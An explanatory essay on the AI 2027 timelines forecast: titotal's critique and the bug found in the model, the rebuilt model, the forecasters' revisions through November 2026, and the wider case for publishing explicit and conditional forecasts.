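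Sixteen doublings would turn 15 minutes into about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. That is close to what Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last or 10% less time.

Equal doublings: 16 × 4.5 = 72 months

Each doubling 10% shorter: 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16) ÷ (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months

The forecasters gave each of these patterns a 45% chance, and gave a 10% chance that each doubling would take longer than the last. They then shortened the wait further because they expected AI to speed up AI research. To get a spread of dates, they repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain numbers.

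The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between the tasks and the real job, such as working with much larger programs. With Lifland's numbers, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028.

### What a physicist found in the code

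In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's write-up. The write-up contained hardly any equations, so titotal worked them out from its descriptions and the roughly 300 lines of code.

One objection concerns the doublings that keep getting shorter. However many there are, they can never add up to more than this:

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

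The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at 15 nanoseconds. Titotal thought this was a strange property for a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) answers that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the initial doubling time. It also argues that the horizon has to become infinite at some point, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no longest task. This is a reasonable defence of the curve's shape, but it doesn't show when the horizon would become infinite.

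Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it fitted the past. This exposed a mistake in how the code calculated the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The forecasters put the speed-up at 1.1 times in early 2025 and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, and the code filled in the values between. For the halfway point, it took the geometric mean of the totals (1.1 and 8.5). It should have taken the geometric mean of the extra speed (0.1 and 7.5) and added one.

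As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

As intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore greatly overestimated the speed of research in the middle of the forecast. When run backwards, it gave speed-ups below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later. The project concedes that it would have caught the mistake itself if it had checked the model against the past before publishing.

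The project had offered rewards for criticism. It paid $500 to titotal and $500 to Peter Johnson, who had reported other problems. Fixing everything they raised, along with a few smaller problems the forecasters found themselves, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Critics make mistakes too, and a published write-up lets critics and forecasters correct each other. The forecasters had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their own estimates of when AI would match the best people, which differed from the curve. Titotal was right that the write-up made this hard to see, and the project has since clarified it. But titotal had also claimed that the write-up left those estimates out altogether, and withdrew the claim when the forecasters pointed to the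 table that contained them.

Criticism of this quality was scarce. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, yet only two of them earned a payment. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario.

### Whether a weak model is better than none

The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone should publish such a model. Titotal thinks a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a record of fitting data before people plan their lives around it, and that this one had neither. To show how many forecasts the data allow, titotal drew six curves, each a defensible reading of METR's results. One reached the superhuman coder in less than a year, others took up to ten years, and one never reached it. Titotal endorsed none of them and declined to offer a rival forecast, arguing that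 a precise date would only make people overconfident. Titotal thinks people should instead make plans that hold up however AI turns out.

The AI Futures Project likes the point about the curves and accepts that nobody can forecast AI with the certainty of physics. It replies that the alternative is unaided intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. If she ignores AI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work for decades. Planning for "extreme uncertainty" still requires her to make an assumption. She could spread the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or she could give some weight to what AI companies expect. Both are ways of being very uncertain, but they lead to different choices.

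The law-school argument shows that people need some probability, stated or not, but not that this model gives a better one than an informed guess would. Lifland says that his explicit models seem far better than his earlier estimates, but nobody has scored the two against each other. Titotal reports no measurements of readers' confidence before and after seeing the model.

The project's other defence is that publishing let people find the errors, and the bug is good evidence for that. Lifland's changing forecasts also support it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his medians for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. His median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 in mid-2024,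 all before he had a model. He writes that he has forgotten exactly why he made both of the 2024 changes. In July 2025 he moved from 2031 to 2033, and he can name the corrections to the model as one of the reasons.

### Readers who took the story for the forecast

The team chose the story's date before doing most of the work on the timelines model, though many readers assumed that the model had produced it. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, over a year before publication, when 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median. By the time the team did most of the modelling, near the end, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The forecast served mainly to explain why the team found the date plausible.

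A graph on the website added to the confusion. It showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the curve was a simplified sketch rather than output from the model. Each doubling in the sketch was meant to take 15% less time than the last, and the project later found that a bug had distorted it. Two of the scenario's writers, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, shared versions of the graph when new AI systems landed near the line, and presented this as some support for their prediction. Titotal objected that matching a curve the model didn't produce is no evidence for the model.

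The AI Futures Project apologised, but thinks the harm was small. Its actual model predicted slower progress in 2025 than the sketch did, so plotting the new results against the model would have made them look like stronger evidence for early dates. The project may be right about the direction of the error, but readers couldn't have known it because they were comparing the results with the sketch instead of the model.

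Several newspapers made a different mistake when the project published longer forecasts at the end of 2025. They reported that the team had delayed its prediction from 2027 to the 2030s, but 2027 had been the team's most likely single year, and the later figures were medians. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the AI will probably arrive later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the story came out, and later moved to about 2030. Some papers also mistook Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's, because the project's website showed Lifland's by default. So even when an explicit model is open to inspection, most of its audience can end up with the wrong forecast if they see a story and a title first.

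### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new version has three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then automates the choice and interpretation of experiments, which the project calls research taste, and finally improves itself. With every input set to its median and each doubling shorter than the last, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, while the new one gives December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

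| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 |
| New estimates of other numbers, mostly about time horizons | 1 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| Limits on the computing power available for experiments | 1 |

The first row includes the bug that titotal found and an assumption the builders had not realised they were making. In the old model, an AI that doubled the pace of software research would keep it doubled for ever, although new ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. The builders say that improving the model changed their views more than the new evidence about AI did. Much of the benefit of a written model therefore came from re-examining it.

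Much of the judgement behind the model stayed tacit. By the project's own account, only some of the model's numbers rest on data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses". One of these guesses is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. To avoid choosing a value that would give the date he expected, Lifland made his estimates without looking at what they implied. He estimated how hard it is to get from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks, compared with getting from one week to four weeks, and from one year to four years. The first comparison implied that each doubling takes 93% as much progress as the last, and the second implied 70%. With the old starting doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaving out everything else in the model, these two values give very different times to reach an infinite horizon.

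4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.93) ≈ 64 months

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 15 months

Lifland settled on a median of 92%, partly because 70% fitted the past badly. A reader who disagrees can enter another number on the project's website and see the new date immediately. But the choice of 92% over 85% rests mostly on Lifland's sense of what long programming projects are like.

### Adjusting the model's answer

Each forecaster publishes an all-things-considered forecast beside the model's and explains the difference. In December 2025 the new model, with Lifland's numbers, gave a median of late 2030 for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Lifland moved this to mid-2032. His main reasons were that the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found and that it left out possible shortages of training data.

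Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. His intuition told him that the automated coder was less than five years away, and he has some reason to trust it, having written a well-regarded 2021 forecast almost entirely by intuition. But he decided that this time his intuition, rather than the model, was probably wrong. He also mentioned private information, which readers could not check, that pointed to earlier dates.

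The record of the bail judges and hiring managers is little help in deciding whether Lifland should trust his model, because nobody has fitted that model to outcomes. He does cite a success for his own judgement. In April 2025 his model's second method gave December 2028 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder, while he said 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But he was comparing his adjustment with a newer model, and no superhuman coder had yet arrived to check it against.

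Publishing both numbers, rather than only the final one, lets a critic see that Lifland added about a year and a half, and dispute the data shortage separately from the undiscovered mistakes. The undiscovered mistakes are harder to argue with, because they would justify a change of almost any size.

### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new test results from METR that showed time horizons doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The update records this change and the reason for it, but the new estimate still depends on his impression of the model.

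In March, Cotra reported a similar surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had forecast that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though with a range from 5 to 66. Because she had given a number, a date and a range, she could tell quickly that she had probably been too cautious, whereas her forecast for 2050 could not be checked so early.

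The AI Futures Project checked the early predictions in its own scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The February figure was higher when each prediction was counted separately instead of grouped by type, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

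By August the forecasters trusted time horizons less, because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast the date. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at leading companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20.

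Doublings needed: log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

Time needed: 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

Uncertainty in the inputs could change the forecast date substantially. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought its method underestimated the speed-up. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to about May 2029.

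Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date in the full model. The agreement is weaker support for that date than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views, and said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

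On 10 November, the project published its largest change yet. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

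They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. The table shows how the two main forecasters' published medians have changed. Its rows are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ. An automated coder is somewhat easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, and an AI researcher is harder than either.

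| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November surprise supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Titotal had warned that models like this one understate how uncertain the future is, and this one did, although it predicted slower progress than occurred, not faster. But the forecasters could see how far off it was only because they had a written probability to compare with METR's estimate. They then looked for the faulty part of the model and published a list of candidates, but reached no firm conclusion.

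One of their new estimates used only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, and gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. The model had assigned those futures a very low probability, so the estimate depends on the model's extreme cases being accurate, even though the model had just proved wrong about the present. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

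Karthik Tadepalli published an outside criticism within two weeks. He had already checked METR's report and largely confirmed it, but had since become less comfortable with that position. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that the report is evidence only about how fast AI is automating AI research. The project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. People who expect this to take much longer usually think AI will need slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI research, which METR's report doesn't address. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't take a side. Because the model has separate stages, he could say which step the new evidence leaves untested. He also thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

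These revisions don't show that the forecasts have become more accurate. Criticism and rebuilding moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from 2027 to the early 2030s, and new evidence has since moved it most of the way back. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the version with the bugs will have been closer than the corrected one. The bugs would still be mistakes, but errors can cancel out, as they did for one of the groups that modelled caesium after Chernobyl. Correcting only some of them can therefore make a model's answer less accurate.

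### Probabilities without reasons

Tadepalli and titotal had a model to examine, but forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, where thousands of people forecast public events, mainly produce probabilities. In 2024 Dan Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, complained that these platforms rarely publish usable reasons with their numbers. A minister who reads only that a ceasefire has a 30% chance of lasting a year cannot tell what the forecasters assumed or what news should change her mind. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in this complaint because its tools produce written reasons.

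The gap exists partly because the platforms score people on accuracy, so a forecaster gains little from spending an hour explaining a number. A median of 200 forecasts also has no single line of reasoning behind it. Asking for more comments would only partly help, since reasons alone don't determine a number.

Conditional forecasts may help more. Since 2022 Metaculus has run paired questions in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. Modellers can use these estimates as inputs. For example, forecasters might give a 20% chance that a larger company will buy the drug firm, and put the chance of approval within two years at 45% if it does and 25% if it doesn't.

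0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.29

If the same crowd gives 40% when asked about approval directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong, and the forecasters know which ones to check. If the purchase goes through, the model's forecast becomes 45% without anyone having to start again. Comparing the forecasts with and without the purchase also shows how much the purchase matters. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed AI specialists and experienced forecasters to find questions about the next few years whose answers would most change their estimates of the danger from AI. It arranged the questions in trees, so that each answer leads to a further question.

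A conditional forecast is easy to misuse. A drug may be more likely to win approval after a purchase only because large companies buy the most promising drugs, in which case finding a buyer wouldn't improve the firm's chances. Also, only one forecast in each pair can be scored, because only one of the two conditions can come true. The AI Futures Project's own dates have had this problem since August 2026, when they became forecasts of what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will be able to say whether the dates were right.
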